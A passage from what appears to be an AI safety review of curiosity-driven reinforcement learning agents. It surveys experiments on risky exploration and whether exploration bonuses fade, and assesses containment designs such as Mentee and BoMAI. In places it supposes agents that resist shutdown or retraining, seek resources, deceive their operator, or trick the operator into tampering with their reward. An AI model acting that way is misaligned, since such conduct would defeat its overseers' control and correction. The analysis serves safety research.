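*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda et al., 2018) describes agents that seem much less careful. These agents received both game points and an exploration bonus. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of connected rooms full of hazards, an agent that had collected all the points it could reliably get would often keep interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers called this behaviour "dancing with skulls" and saw something similar in Pitfall!. They suggest that dangerous situations may remain novel because they are hard to reach, so the agent has experienced them less often than safe ones.

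This is an impression from watching the agents play. The paper doesn't report how many agents danced, how long they kept it up or how often they died doing it. It also doesn't compare them with an agent that had no bonus, which might stay near a skull just because it had no incentive to go elsewhere.

Burda and colleagues plotted the novelty bonus over one episode and labelled the events behind many of its peaks. Eight of the labelled peaks coincide with narrow escapes from an enemy and four with the loss of a life. In that episode, danger and even dying brought the agent novelty, although one episode cannot show how typical this was.

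The plot also shows that "death" can mean either losing a life or reaching game over. The agent lost lives during the episode and kept playing, whereas game over would have sent it back to the start. Because restarting is dull, the agent has a reason to avoid game over, but that gives it no reason to avoid losing a life when it has others left.

### How one drive can produce both behaviours

Suppose that a stunt, such as jumping over a skull, earns the agent an extra bonus $b$ compared with a safe move and kills it with probability $p$. Let $V_{\text{alive}}$ be the reward the agent can expect afterwards if it survives, and $V_{\text{dead}}$ the reward it can expect after dying. The stunt is worthwhile when

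$$b > p\,(V_{\text{alive}} - V_{\text{dead}})$$

An agent with plenty left to explore might have $V_{\text{alive}} = 10$. If it dies, it needs 100 dull steps to get back to where it was, and reward at each step counts 0.99 times as much as reward at the step before, so $V_{\text{dead}} = 10 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 3.7$. At a 10 percent risk of death, the expected loss is $0.1 \times (10 - 3.7) = 0.63$, so the stunt has to bring more than 0.63 in reward to be worth the risk.

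Later the agent has seen nearly everything within reach, so $V_{\text{alive}}$ has fallen to 1 and $V_{\text{dead}}$ to about 0.37. It has also become good at jumping and fails only once in a hundred attempts. Any bonus above 0.0063 is now enough for it to take the risk, a hundredth of what it needed earlier, although its reward formula hasn't changed.

This works only if the skull is still somewhat novel, as Burda and colleagues suggest it is. They also rescaled the bonus during training, which can let a small leftover bonus keep its influence.

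Game points may add to the effect. In this experiment, the curiosity reward continued past game over but the points did not, so the agent stood to lose points by dying only until it had collected all it could. This would explain why the dancing began when it did, but nobody has shown that it is the cause.

The two observations can both be true, since an agent that jumps over a skull for an hour without touching it is both avoiding death and seeking danger. This behavior is still a problem in a laboratory robot, because its skill may fail and the people nearby have not agreed to the risk.

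### Agents that maximise the variety of their future

A different kind of agent avoids death because of how its designers define death. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, gave agents no task and no reward for novelty. Their goal was to keep their future paths as varied as possible:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \bigl(\alpha\, H(A \mid s_t) + \beta\, H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\bigr)\right]$$

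The first entropy measures how varied the agent's choice of action is, and the second measures how unpredictable the result is. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each counts, and $\gamma$ discounts future rewards. Like empowerment, this reward doesn't fade with experience.

Death is modeled as a state where the only action is to stay put and only one result is possible, so both entropies remain zero forever. An agent with nine moves and $\beta = 0$ can earn a reward of up to $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ per step while alive, which gives it a strong reason to stay alive.

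In one experiment, the agent lived in four rooms, each with food in a corner, and lost energy at every step. It visited all four rooms and went straight to the food when its energy ran low. A comparison agent that maximised food spent most of its time near one food source, even though the researchers had tuned its randomness so that it survived as long as the first agent. An agent that moved at random starved before it had explored much.

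Another agent played a mouse that shared its world with a cat. It lured the cat around an obstacle to clear the way to the food, going clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. An agent rewarded only for staying alive went clockwise 90 percent of the time. When the mouse had little energy left, it would risk being caught to avoid starving.

The researchers also tested a cart balancing a pole, which "died" if the pole tipped more than 36 degrees or the cart hit the edge. The agent rewarded for survival kept the pole nearly upright, while the variety-seeking agent swung it from side to side. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk, jump and spin without instructions, and it ranged further than a survival-seeking robot with a similar lifespan.

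The researchers measured positions, angles, speeds and directions of travel, but words like "dancing", "playful" and "teases" are their descriptions of what the videos look like. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also call the behaviour "somewhat risky" when food and safety are assured, as when the cart runs close to the edge. This resembles the skull dance but has a different cause. These agents take risks because the most cautious behaviour leaves them too little variety, not because familiar safe places become less rewarding.

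These experiments are also weaker evidence about trained agents than the videos suggest. Except in the experiment with the four-legged robot, the researchers calculated the best policy from the known rules of each world. The agents didn't have to discover that death was bad, because the calculation already took that into account.

The result depends on the assumption that nothing varies after the agent dies. Suppose instead that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1 and the dead agent still registers one of ten equally likely events at each step. It has no choices left, but the second entropy alone is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, slightly more than the 2.2 it could get from choosing among nine moves in a predictable world, so the same objective now favours dying. A milder effect appeared in the cart experiment when one half of the track had unpredictable controls. Raising $\beta$ drew the cart to that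 half, which could shorten its life considerably.

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extended the work to agents that can't see everything. Their world is a five-by-five grid with food sources in opposite corners, and the agent has to visit a source to learn whether it holds food. The paper compared a variety-seeking agent with an active inference agent, which seeks states it prefers and observations that leave little doubt about the world. The active inference agent's only preference was to avoid running out of energy.

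The active inference agent had an adjustable level of randomness in its choices. Lowering it made the agent live longer but kept it near one food source. At the setting where the two agents had comparable lifespans and similarly random choices, the variety-seeker travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for the active inference agent. So in this small world, an agent could explore widely without dying sooner.

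The designers gave both agents their aversion to death, the active inference agent through a stated preference and the variety-seeker through a value of zero for running out of energy. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote report that Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that the main difference between the two approaches is that active inference states the constraint that keeps an agent alive, while the variety-seeker's objective leaves it implicit. Neither agent is evidence that a drive for variety produces self-preservation by itself.

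### Agents that avoid surprise

If novelty draws agents towards danger, rewarding the opposite might keep them safe. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents with the reward

$$r(s_t) = \log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t)$$

where $p_{\theta_{t-1}}$ is a model of the situations the agent has met so far in the current episode. Familiar situations earn more. The agent can accept some surprise now to avoid more later. In one maze, it learned to search for doors whose positions changed from game to game, because behind them lay a room that its pursuers couldn't enter. It needed an added novelty bonus during training to discover this.

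In Tetris, where new blocks keep falling whatever the player does, the surprise-avoiding agent learned to clear rows and eventually had no deaths per episode, matching an agent trained directly not to die. Two novelty-seeking agents, one trained with the prediction-error reward of Pathak and colleagues and the other with random network distillation, built increasingly varied piles of blocks, and their scores got worse. In Doom, the surprise-avoiding agent learned to dodge fireballs, while the novelty-seeking agents took more damage as training went on.

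The agents differed most when controlling a simulated humanoid that began each episode sliding towards a cliff. The surprise-avoider braced itself against the ground at the edge, while the novelty-seekers learned to jump off. The researchers measured how often each agent fell, averaged over 12 runs. They interpreted the novelty-seekers' behaviour as maximising "the variety (and quantity) of falls", which is consistent with the reward.

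Berseth and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier Atari results to how stable the game worlds are. A novelty-seeking agent has to develop skills in a stable world, where little happens unless it does something clever, but not in an unstable world, where surprising events happen on their own. To check this, they measured how varied the agents' situations were. In one of the Doom levels, the novelty-seeking agent met no more variety than an agent acting at random, and the surprise-avoiding agent met far less.

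They deliberately chose unstable worlds for their main tests and expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games. The agents they compared also differed in two ways. The surprise-avoider sought familiarity and judged it within a single episode, while the others sought novelty and judged it against everything they had seen. The cliff result therefore shows that novelty rewards can teach an agent to destroy itself in a simulator, but it doesn't isolate the cause.

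An agent that avoids surprise could be dangerous too. The Doom agents also learned to shoot their enemies, and killing an enemy stops its unpredictable fireballs. People cause many unpredictable events, so such an agent might have an incentive to act against them, including an operator who wanted to retrain it.

### A newer experiment that counts deaths

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, put agents in a grid world with walls, slippery ice and deadly lava. They counted both the new places each agent found and the times it died, which the 2018 studies had not done. The simpler of their two kinds of agent kept a table of how often each action led to each result and ran for 10,000 steps in each of five rounds.

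The agent that sought information gain discovered the most, but it often died. It kept returning to the ice to learn how it would slide, and sometimes slid into the lava, though the lava itself didn't attract it. These agents often failed to distinguish what was still learnable from pure noise, which an ideal information-seeker would ignore.

The agent rewarded only for empowerment never died, because it never left its starting position. Adding an information gain reward to the empowerment reward led to more discoveries per death than information gain alone. The agent with both rewards explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it learned that it had no control there.

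The second kind of agent learned a model of the world from pixels and ran for a million steps. Combining the rewards helped less here, and the empowerment-seeking agent explored its first room but didn't get past the narrow exit. The clearer result from the first kind of agent may therefore not hold in richer worlds. Mantiuk and colleagues say that their grids leave out the challenges of open-ended worlds.

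Death often gives an agent no direct feedback, so Sanchez and Sahin (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, add a separate fear signal instead of relying on curiosity or control to keep the agent alive. The signal is modelled on the early development of the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. Their agent learned to avoid death in a simulated environment called Miniworld Sidewalk. Such a signal makes a robot more careful, but it also gives the robot a stronger reason to avoid anything it has learned to treat as death.

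### Varying what follows death

Researchers could test the explanation that curious agents avoid death because restarts are dull. They would train identical agents in the same game with the same reward, change only what happens after game over, and count deaths and near misses. The table applies the earlier formula to an agent with $V_{\text{alive}} = 10$ that is considering a stunt with a 10 percent risk of death. The numbers are invented, and the experiment would test only the order of the rows.

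| What follows death | $V_{\text{dead}}$ | Bonus needed to justify the stunt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, ever | 0 | More than 1.00 |
| The familiar start, 100 dull steps from the frontier | 3.7 | More than 0.63 |
| A new level as interesting as the current one | 10 | Anything above zero |
| A new level half as interesting again | 15 | None; the agent would give up as much as 0.5 to take the risk |

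If agents avoid death because the restart is dull, they should seek death out when it leads to a new level. More deaths in that case would confirm this explanation. If the number of deaths stayed the same, their survival would have to come from something else, such as skills they learned for other reasons.

Burda and colleagues came close to this experiment in Montezuma's Revenge. They trained agents on the exploration bonus alone. Some agents counted only the bonus they could earn before game over, while others also counted what they could earn afterward. The second group explored more rooms, and one run found 21 of the level's 24. This fits the researchers' suspicion that an agent becomes too cautious if it treats death as the end of all reward. But they reported rooms and scores, not deaths, and the game sent both kinds of agent back to the same familiar start.

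They also foresaw that if game points carried over in the same way, an agent could find some points near the start, deliberately get itself killed, and repeat this forever. A curious agent that restarted somewhere new each time might do the same for novelty. An operator who restarts a system is in a similar position to the game. Making shutdown attractive is therefore not an obvious fix for an agent that avoids dull restarts, because exciting restarts could give it a reason to provoke them.

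The setup in the first row of the table is the hardest to build because almost every simulator restarts. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) calls an agent "mortal" if it faces states where it can't continue and no outside reset will rescue it. Even then, a training algorithm can learn from the deaths of other agents. Burda and colleagues typically ran 128 copies of a game side by side, and an experimenter could let each copy end permanently and train the surviving agents on the record of those deaths. That would show whether curiosity makes an agent careful when it has no second attempt, which none of the games tested here could show.

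## Whether exploration bonuses fade in theory and in training

The agents that danced with skulls were chasing a novelty bonus that should have been shrinking. The strongest argument that curiosity stays bounded is that if exploration bonuses shrink with experience, a curious agent should explore less over time without its operators intervening. This argument works well for an agent that seeks information in a small, fixed world, but less well in actual training, partly because designers often treat a fading bonus as a fault and repair it.

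### What a shrinking bonus adds up to

Under the simple count bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$, the 10,000th visit to a place pays only 0.01. The total for $N$ visits is roughly

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \approx 2\sqrt{N} - 1.46$$

so 10,000 visits to the same place pay about 199 altogether. One visit each to 10,000 new places pays 10,000, or fifty times as much. Burda and colleagues mention that some designers use $1/n$ instead. The 10,000 visits to one place then pay only 9.8, but the 10,000 new places still pay 10,000. A bonus that fades faster in each place therefore gives the agent a stronger reason to move on.

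Suppose the agent can also get a reward of 0.05 per step by working at a bench. Once it has visited every other place 400 times, the bonus for another visit has fallen to 0.05, and from then on work gives the larger reward. This takes 40,000 steps with 100 places and 400 million steps with a million places. If the supply of new places is unlimited and every step can lead to one, the bonus stays at 1 and the agent never has a reason to return to the bench.

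### The limit on information gain

Defenders of curiosity have a better argument when the reward is information gain. An agent that considers a million worlds equally likely starts with about 20 bits of uncertainty, which is the entropy of its prior. The information it expects from an observation is the amount by which it expects that entropy to fall. Over a sequence of observations, the intermediate terms cancel:

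$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{gain}_t\right] = H(\text{prior}) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[H(\text{beliefs after } T \text{ steps})\bigr] \le H(\text{prior})$$

The inequality holds because the remaining entropy cannot be negative. So this agent can't expect to gain more than 20 bits in total, whatever it does and however long it runs. On average, at most 200 steps can have an expected gain of 0.1 bits or more.

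The bound assumes a list of separate candidate worlds. A robot measuring the friction in a joint can keep learning further decimal places, so its total gain may have no limit. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that even then the gain from each new observation goes to zero, so the value of any policy with the bonus converges to its value without the bonus. Their proof requires that the rules of the world stay fixed and that the agent's starting beliefs don't rule out the truth. Prediction-error rewards have no such guarantee in a noisy world.

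They also calculate how fast the gain fades. After $n$ observations it shrinks at the rate

$$n^{-1/(2+d/\alpha)}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions the agent has to learn about and $\alpha$ measures how smoothly the world responds to small changes. The table applies this formula to show how many times more observations the agent needs before the gain falls to a tenth.

| Dimensions | Rougher world ($\alpha = 1$) | Smoother world ($\alpha = 2$) |
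|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 thousand | 1 thousand |
| 6 | 100 million | 100 thousand |
| 10 | 1 trillion | 10 million |

These rates are for an agent that samples at random. Caron and colleagues note that an agent that chooses its observations well may do better. Still, a bonus that provably goes to zero can take longer to fade than any realistic training run lasts.

### How exploration dies away in BayesExp and Inq

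BayesExp, which Lattimore and Hutter designed in 2014, starts a burst of exploration only when it expects to gain more information than a set threshold. The threshold falls over time, so the bursts can continue, but they take up a shrinking share of the agent's time. If the threshold instead stayed at 0.1 bits, an agent with 20 bits of uncertainty could expect at most 200 bursts.

Inq decides at random whether to explore. At each step, its chance of taking the next action in an $m$-step plan for gathering information is

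$$\rho = \min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\ \eta\, V^{\text{IG}}\right\}$$

where $V^{\text{IG}}$ is the information it expects from the plan and $\eta$ is a scaling factor. With $\eta = 1$, Inq follows a one-step plan that promises 0.3 units of information with probability 0.3, and one that promises 0.001 units with probability 0.001. The first term keeps long plans rare. Inq continues a two-step plan with a chance of at most 1/12 per step, so it completes such a plan at most once in 144 opportunities.

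Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq's total chance of exploring goes to zero, because a prior with finite entropy leaves only a finite amount to learn. But Inq can still keep exploring forever. For one-step plans, their proof limits the sum of the *squares* of the exploration probabilities. An agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ would satisfy that limit, because the squares add up to only 1.64, yet it never stops exploring for good. Inq can therefore still try everything eventually, as the theorem about destruction and incapacity requires.

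The proof also depends on the prior. Cohen and colleagues make a world's weight fall slightly faster with complexity than AIXI does, so that the prior's entropy is finite. Their bound on exploration in the real world is that entropy divided by the probability the agent initially gave to the real world. If this probability was $2^{-100}$, the bound is about $10^{30}$ times the entropy. This worst-case bound is probably very loose, since in a deterministic world such an agent can never experience more than 100 bits of surprise in total. Still, a proof that exploration is finite can be compatible with an enormous amount of it.

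### What the last bits cost

The entropy bound limits how much an agent can learn, but not the resources it uses to learn it. The first 19 bits might come from looking around a room and the last from sending a probe to a distant moon. A pure knowledge-seeker has no other goal that would give it a reason to save the fuel. In the off-switch example, four unread bits were enough to make resistance worthwhile.

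The bound is more useful for an agent that also has a task. Let $\pi_{\text{task}}$ be the policy that earns the most task reward, and let $\pi$ be the policy that maximises task reward plus $\eta$ times information gain. Since $\pi$ does at least as well on the combined total, any task reward it gives up must come back as information. Therefore

$$J_{\text{task}}(\pi_{\text{task}}) - J_{\text{task}}(\pi) \le \eta\, H(\text{prior})$$

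where $J_{\text{task}}$ is the task reward that the agent expects. Suppose that a delivery robot earns 1 per parcel, starts with 20 bits of uncertainty and has $\eta = 0.1$. By its own estimate, it will never sacrifice more than two parcels to curiosity over its whole life. A count bonus in an open-ended world gives no such guarantee.

A realistic agent has far more to learn. With a billion bits of uncertainty, the same robot could sacrifice up to 100 million parcels. Learning one bit per second, it would take 32 years to learn everything. The guarantee also covers only what the task reward measures. If flooding a basement doesn't delay any parcels, the robot can flood it to gain a hundredth of a bit of information without giving up any task reward.

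### Bonuses that vanish and bonuses that designers revive

Some bonuses fade before the agent has run out of new things to see, because the novelty detector stops working properly. Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš (2023), in *Self-supervised network distillation*, studied this in random network distillation, where one network learns to imitate a fixed random one. They collected 2,700 game states from their best agent in Montezuma's Revenge, trained the novelty detectors only on past states and tested them on later ones. The signal from ordinary random network distillation fell towards zero. They attribute this to the imitating network generalising too well, which lets it predict the fixed network's output even for states it hasn't seen.

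Pecháč and colleagues treated the fading bonus as a defect. They trained the target network as well, so that it kept finding differences between similar scenes, and the bonus for unseen states then stayed well above zero. They tested three versions in ten games, with nine runs for each. In Montezuma's Revenge, the average reward per episode rose from 5.3 with the ordinary method to 8.9 with the best new version, and in Jumper it rose from almost zero to 9.8. Venture showed no clear improvement, and no agent scored anything in Pitfall!, where moving objects kept the scenes hard to predict and the bonus fell very slowly. The new versions also distinguished scenes better, so the scores don't isolate the effect of a longer-lasting bonus. Still, given these results, a designer who wants a better player might prefer a bonus that doesn't fade.

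Rescaling can also keep a bonus from fading. In both of their 2018 studies, Burda and colleagues divided the curiosity reward by a running estimate of how widely its discounted totals varied, because prediction errors can be much larger in one game than in another, and larger early in training than later. But if every raw bonus falls to a tenth of its original size, the spread does too, so the rescaled bonus stays the same.

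How fully normalization offsets the fading of the bonus depends on how much of the training run is included in the running estimate of the bonus's spread. Suppose the spread is 1 during the first half of training and 0.1 during the second. An estimate based only on recent training ends at 0.1, so a raw bonus of 0.1 becomes a reward of 1. An estimate that averages the variance over the whole run ends at about 0.71, so the same raw bonus becomes a reward of only 0.14. Whether the agent's curiosity fades can therefore depend on how the estimate is calculated, which has little to do with what the agent has learned.

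*Adventurer* (2025) goes further by adjusting the average as well:

$$r^{\text{int}} = \frac{B - \mu(B) + \mu(r^{\text{ext}})}{\sigma(B)}$$

Here $B$ is the raw bonus, $r^{\text{ext}}$ is the task reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are running estimates of average and spread. The rescaled bonus keeps varying by about one unit, however small the raw bonus becomes. A familiar enough place can earn a negative bonus, which gives the agent a reason to leave.

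Other designs erase the record of what the agent has seen. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) studied episodic bonuses in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*. These bonuses start afresh in every episode, so experience from earlier episodes doesn't reduce them. If an agent enters the same room once in each of 10,000 episodes, a $1/\sqrt{n}$ bonus adds up to 199 when visits are counted over the agent's whole life, and to 10,000 when the count resets each episode.

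They tested the E3B bonus, which resets in this way, in a game where the agent has to find an invisible path across a grid. A wrong step sends it back to the start, so it has to remember where the path goes. One version of the game rewarded only success, while another also gave a reward of 0.1 for each step of progress. Each combination had ten training runs of 20 million steps, and the table gives the average success rates near the end of training for five kinds of neural memory.

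| Memory | Success only, no bonus | Success only, with E3B | Progress reward, no bonus | Progress reward, with E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.31 |

The E3B bonus helped when the task gave little guidance, and the gain was very large in two cases. When the game already rewarded progress, the same bonus lowered the success rate in four of the five cases. Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute this drop to E3B's reward at every step, which competes with the task reward. A second bonus, NovelD, rewards only first visits within an episode and did much less harm.

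### Methods that put the task first

A designer can also decide in advance when curiosity ends. Caron and colleagues describe a scaling factor for the bonus that decreases with time. If it falls steadily from 1 to 0 over a million steps, the bonus for first visiting a new place is half its usual size at the midpoint and zero at the end. This limits curiosity even in an endless world, where a bonus based on visit counts would persist because there are always new places to visit. But it works only if someone sets the schedule and nobody switches the bonus back on to help a deployed agent learn.

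*MAXINFORL* (Sukhija, Coros and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of ending or limiting an exploration bonus. Two of the agents pursued only curiosity for the first 25 percent of their experience and only the task after that. A third used a fixed mix of the two rewards. A fourth used a rule that Chen and others proposed in 2022, which lets the agent be curious only if it does at least as well on the task as an agent trained on the task alone.

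Of these methods, Chen's rule is the closest to guaranteeing that the task comes first. In tests with a simulated pendulum, cart and walking robot, Sukhija and colleagues penalized large movements, so that an agent could settle for doing nothing. Chen's rule quickly reduced the weight on curiosity to zero, and the agent did poorly. Agents with a separate curiosity phase did better, though the researchers had tuned the length of that phase by hand. Exploration usually lowers reward before it raises it, so a rule that forbids the loss can also keep the agent from discovering better behavior.

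The method that did best in these tests was Sukhija and colleagues' own, and they used five runs per task. It instead sets a minimum on how much information the agent seeks, raising the weight on information gain whenever the agent seeks less than a slowly updated copy of itself would. This minimum can still fall over time. The method estimates information gain from the disagreement between several learned models of the world. For each quantity the models predict, the bonus is 0.69 if their disagreement is as large as the noise, but only 0.01 if it is a tenth as large. The bonus therefore fades as the models come to agree, but the automatic tuning of its weight is meant to keep the agent from giving up exploration too early.

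Designers of language models have to strike the same balance. *Count Counts* (2025) describes a count-based bonus for training models to reason, and warns that a bonus given too freely encourages aimless exploration. The method discards isolated spikes in the bonus and scales down the rest so that it doesn't outweigh the reward for a correct answer, but this doesn't guarantee that the bonus fades.

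### Whether habits outlast the bonus

When a designer turns off the bonus, the agent keeps the policy that the bonus helped to train. Optimists can appeal to Turner's later view that trained policies do not optimise reward. On this view, a bonus only strengthens whatever actions earned it. Once it has led the agent to the vest in Doom, the task reward guides training from then on, and the agent need not have come to want novelty. If training continues without the bonus, detours that cost task reward should become rarer.

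A simple calculation suggests how fast this would happen. Suppose the agent opens an irrelevant door with a small probability $p$, and each opening costs $\delta$ in task reward. Under the plainest form of policy-gradient training, which adjusts the policy in whatever direction raises expected reward,

$$\frac{1}{p_t} \approx \frac{1}{p_0} + k\,\delta\,t$$

where $p_0$ is the probability when the bonus ends, $t$ is the amount of further training and $k$ is the size of each adjustment. Reducing the habit from 10 percent to 1 percent takes a certain amount of training, and reducing it from 1 percent to 0.1 percent takes about ten times as much. Training can correct the agent only when it opens the door, and it does so less and less often. If opening the door costs nothing, $\delta$ is zero and the habit never fades. Other training methods may remove a costly habit faster, but they also need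 the habit to cost something.

Burda and colleagues saw one sign that learned behaviour can disappear when it is no longer rewarded. An agent they trained with only the novelty bonus did best in Montezuma's Revenge while it was interacting with certain objects, and four of five runs in one setting reached a score of 6,700. Once these interactions became repetitive, the agent had no incentive to continue them, so its scores did not stay high. The agent gave up particular habits, but training was still rewarding it for seeking novelty, so the result doesn't show whether novelty-seeking itself would fade.

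*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) gives a mathematical model of how the strength of exploration affects language models trained on unlabelled problems with rewards for agreeing with the majority answer. Without exploration, the language model eventually settles on one answer, which may be wrong. A simplified case with ten possible answers adds a term that pulls the language model towards giving all ten equally often. The language model still settles on one answer if the term's strength is below 0.1, but keeps giving a variety of answers if it is above about 0.28.

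Between these values, the result depends on where the model starts. If the strength drops from 0.3 to 0.2, a model that gives varied answers will keep giving them, but one that has already settled will stay settled at 0.2. An earlier period of strong exploration can therefore have a lasting effect, though in this model the effect disappears if exploration ends and training continues. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a bonus for rare answers made a small language model more likely to get at least one answer right in 32 attempts, but less likely to be right on a single attempt. Hwang and Hwang varied the strength of exploration but did not test what happens when a designer withdraws an established bonus.

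The opposing argument comes from goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that fits its training but produces the wrong behaviour elsewhere. In a well-known 2022 example, Langosco and others trained agents on levels of the game CoinRun where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the right-hand end. They still handled the game's obstacles well, but they had not learned to go after the coin.

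The same thing could happen with novelty, because games often show players new things as they progress, as Burda and colleagues suggested. In such a game, the task reward keeps reinforcing the search for new places after the bonus has gone. In the calculation above, $\delta$ is then zero or negative, so more training on the same task wouldn't weaken the habit. The habit would show up only in a setting where looking for new places no longer helps, such as a building where every unfamiliar door leads away from the agent's task.

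The agents that Sukhija and colleagues switched from curiosity to the task come closest to a direct test of whether exploratory habits persist. Any habits that remained didn't stop the agents from learning some difficult tasks after the switch. But the researchers measured task reward, which can't reveal habits that don't lower it. A direct test would train matched agents with and without a bonus, remove the bonus, and continue training both on the task for different lengths of time. It would then put them in a new environment with unfamiliar side rooms that don't affect the task reward, and count how often each agent goes in. If the rooms also contained something the agent could break, the test would show whether any leftover curiosity was dangerous.

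## Designs that limit curiosity, and how they have tested

A curious agent can do harm before its curiosity bonus fades. To reduce this risk, designers can change what the agent may do, what earns it reward, or whether it acts at all. Most of these designs address only one or two of the four alleged dangers (gathering resources, resisting shutdown, running irreversible experiments and disregarding people), and researchers have tested them mostly in small test environments.

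### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues, who proved the theorem about destruction and incapacity, also designed an agent called Mentee to avoid these outcomes. Mentee never explores on its own. Most of the time it picks the actions that it expects to bring the most reward. When it has enough to learn, it hands control to a mentor, who may be a person, and watches. It uses information gain only to decide when to defer to the mentor.

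Mentee starts with beliefs about how the world works and about how the mentor behaves. At each step it estimates how much it would learn about both from $m$ steps of mentorship, for every length $m$, and defers with probability

$$\beta = \sum_{m=1}^{\infty} \frac{p_m}{m(m+1)}$$

To get $p_m$, Mentee divides the information it expects from $m$ steps of mentorship by $m$, multiplies by a scaling factor and caps the result at 1. It then averages the result over the current step and the $m-1$ steps before it. Averaging makes it more likely that the mentor stays in charge long enough to complete the $m$ steps that were expected to be informative. The weights $1/(m(m+1))$ add up to 1, and one-step mentorship has a weight of 1/2.

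Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's probability of deferring to its mentor goes to zero, as Inq's probability of exploring does, and that Mentee eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but the proof requires that Mentee's initial list of candidates includes the real world and the mentor's real policy, and that Mentee starts with finite uncertainty.

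Mentee ran on the same grid that had trapped BayesExp, Inq and the Thompson sampling agent. Its mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than the mentor and the other agents. It deferred to the mentor on about 7 percent of steps. A mentor that plays poorly can therefore be enough if it knows the dangers, but the experiment didn't test a mentor that was wrong about some of them.

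Mentee is safe only in how it explores. Cohen and colleagues say it could still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalised badly from what it had seen. The design also doesn't stop it from gathering resources or resisting shutdown to get reward.

A designer could let Mentee act freely and give the mentor a veto. Cohen and colleagues prefer a veto wherever the mentor can recognise danger as it arises, because it interrupts the agent less. But they point out that a mentor may avoid some deadly sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if an agent tried it.

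Asking a mentor for help can also take a lot of the mentor's time. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* scores an agent by multiplying its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, so an agent that is 99.9 percent safe per round has only a 37 percent chance of getting through a thousand rounds. The paper shows that, in general, an algorithm either asks the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The agent can come to ask rarely only if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to be learned in a world without catastrophes.

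### BoMAI and the sealed room

An agent has less reason to gather resources if they would arrive too late to increase its reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent based on this idea, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). BoMAI is designed to maximize only the reward from the current episode. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text on a screen, types replies and enters rewards. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps give zero reward.

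Suppose BoMAI finds a message that would lead the operator to give it control of a power station outside the room. The episode ends and its rewards are fixed before the operator leaves the room, so the plan would earn BoMAI no extra reward even if it worked. Cohen and colleagues present this as an exception to instrumental convergence.

BoMAI also leaves exploration to a human mentor, who is a different person from the operator and takes over for whole episodes. The probability that the mentor takes over is the expected information gain times a scaling factor, capped at 1. As with Mentee, this probability goes to zero, and BoMAI eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor would.

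Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in their own argument. BoMAI's world model might equate reward with whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding. BoMAI could then have an incentive to trick the operator into starting something outside that later changes the stored number. Past experience can't rule out this model if nobody has ever tampered with the memory.

They try to close the gap with BoMAI's starting beliefs. A world model that tracks how the outside world changes during an episode should need more memory than one that assumes nothing outside changes until the door opens. So they multiply a model's initial weight by a factor below 1 for each memory cell it uses during an episode. With a factor of 1/2, a model that needs 20 extra cells starts with about a millionth of the weight it would otherwise have. They prove that as the penalty gets more severe, the probability that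 BoMAI will eventually stop planning with a model that gives it outside ambitions approaches 1.

The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the true one. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues looked at a public leaderboard of game-playing programs and found that the better ones used more memory in larger environments. They call this a proof of concept. No one could run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives. The theorem also does not cover the period before BoMAI's beliefs have settled.

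The argument doesn't cover the operator, who is inside the room. BoMAI loses the rest of its reward if the door opens early, so it has an incentive to keep the operator there until the episode ends. It also earns reward for convincing the operator, whether or not its answers are correct. Cohen and colleagues think trial and error can fix this kind of deception, because it can't help BoMAI gain power outside the room.

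### Learning which actions can be undone

A mentor or a sealed room is of little use to a robot that has to run thousands of small experiments by itself. The robot could explore freely if it knew which of its actions it could undo.

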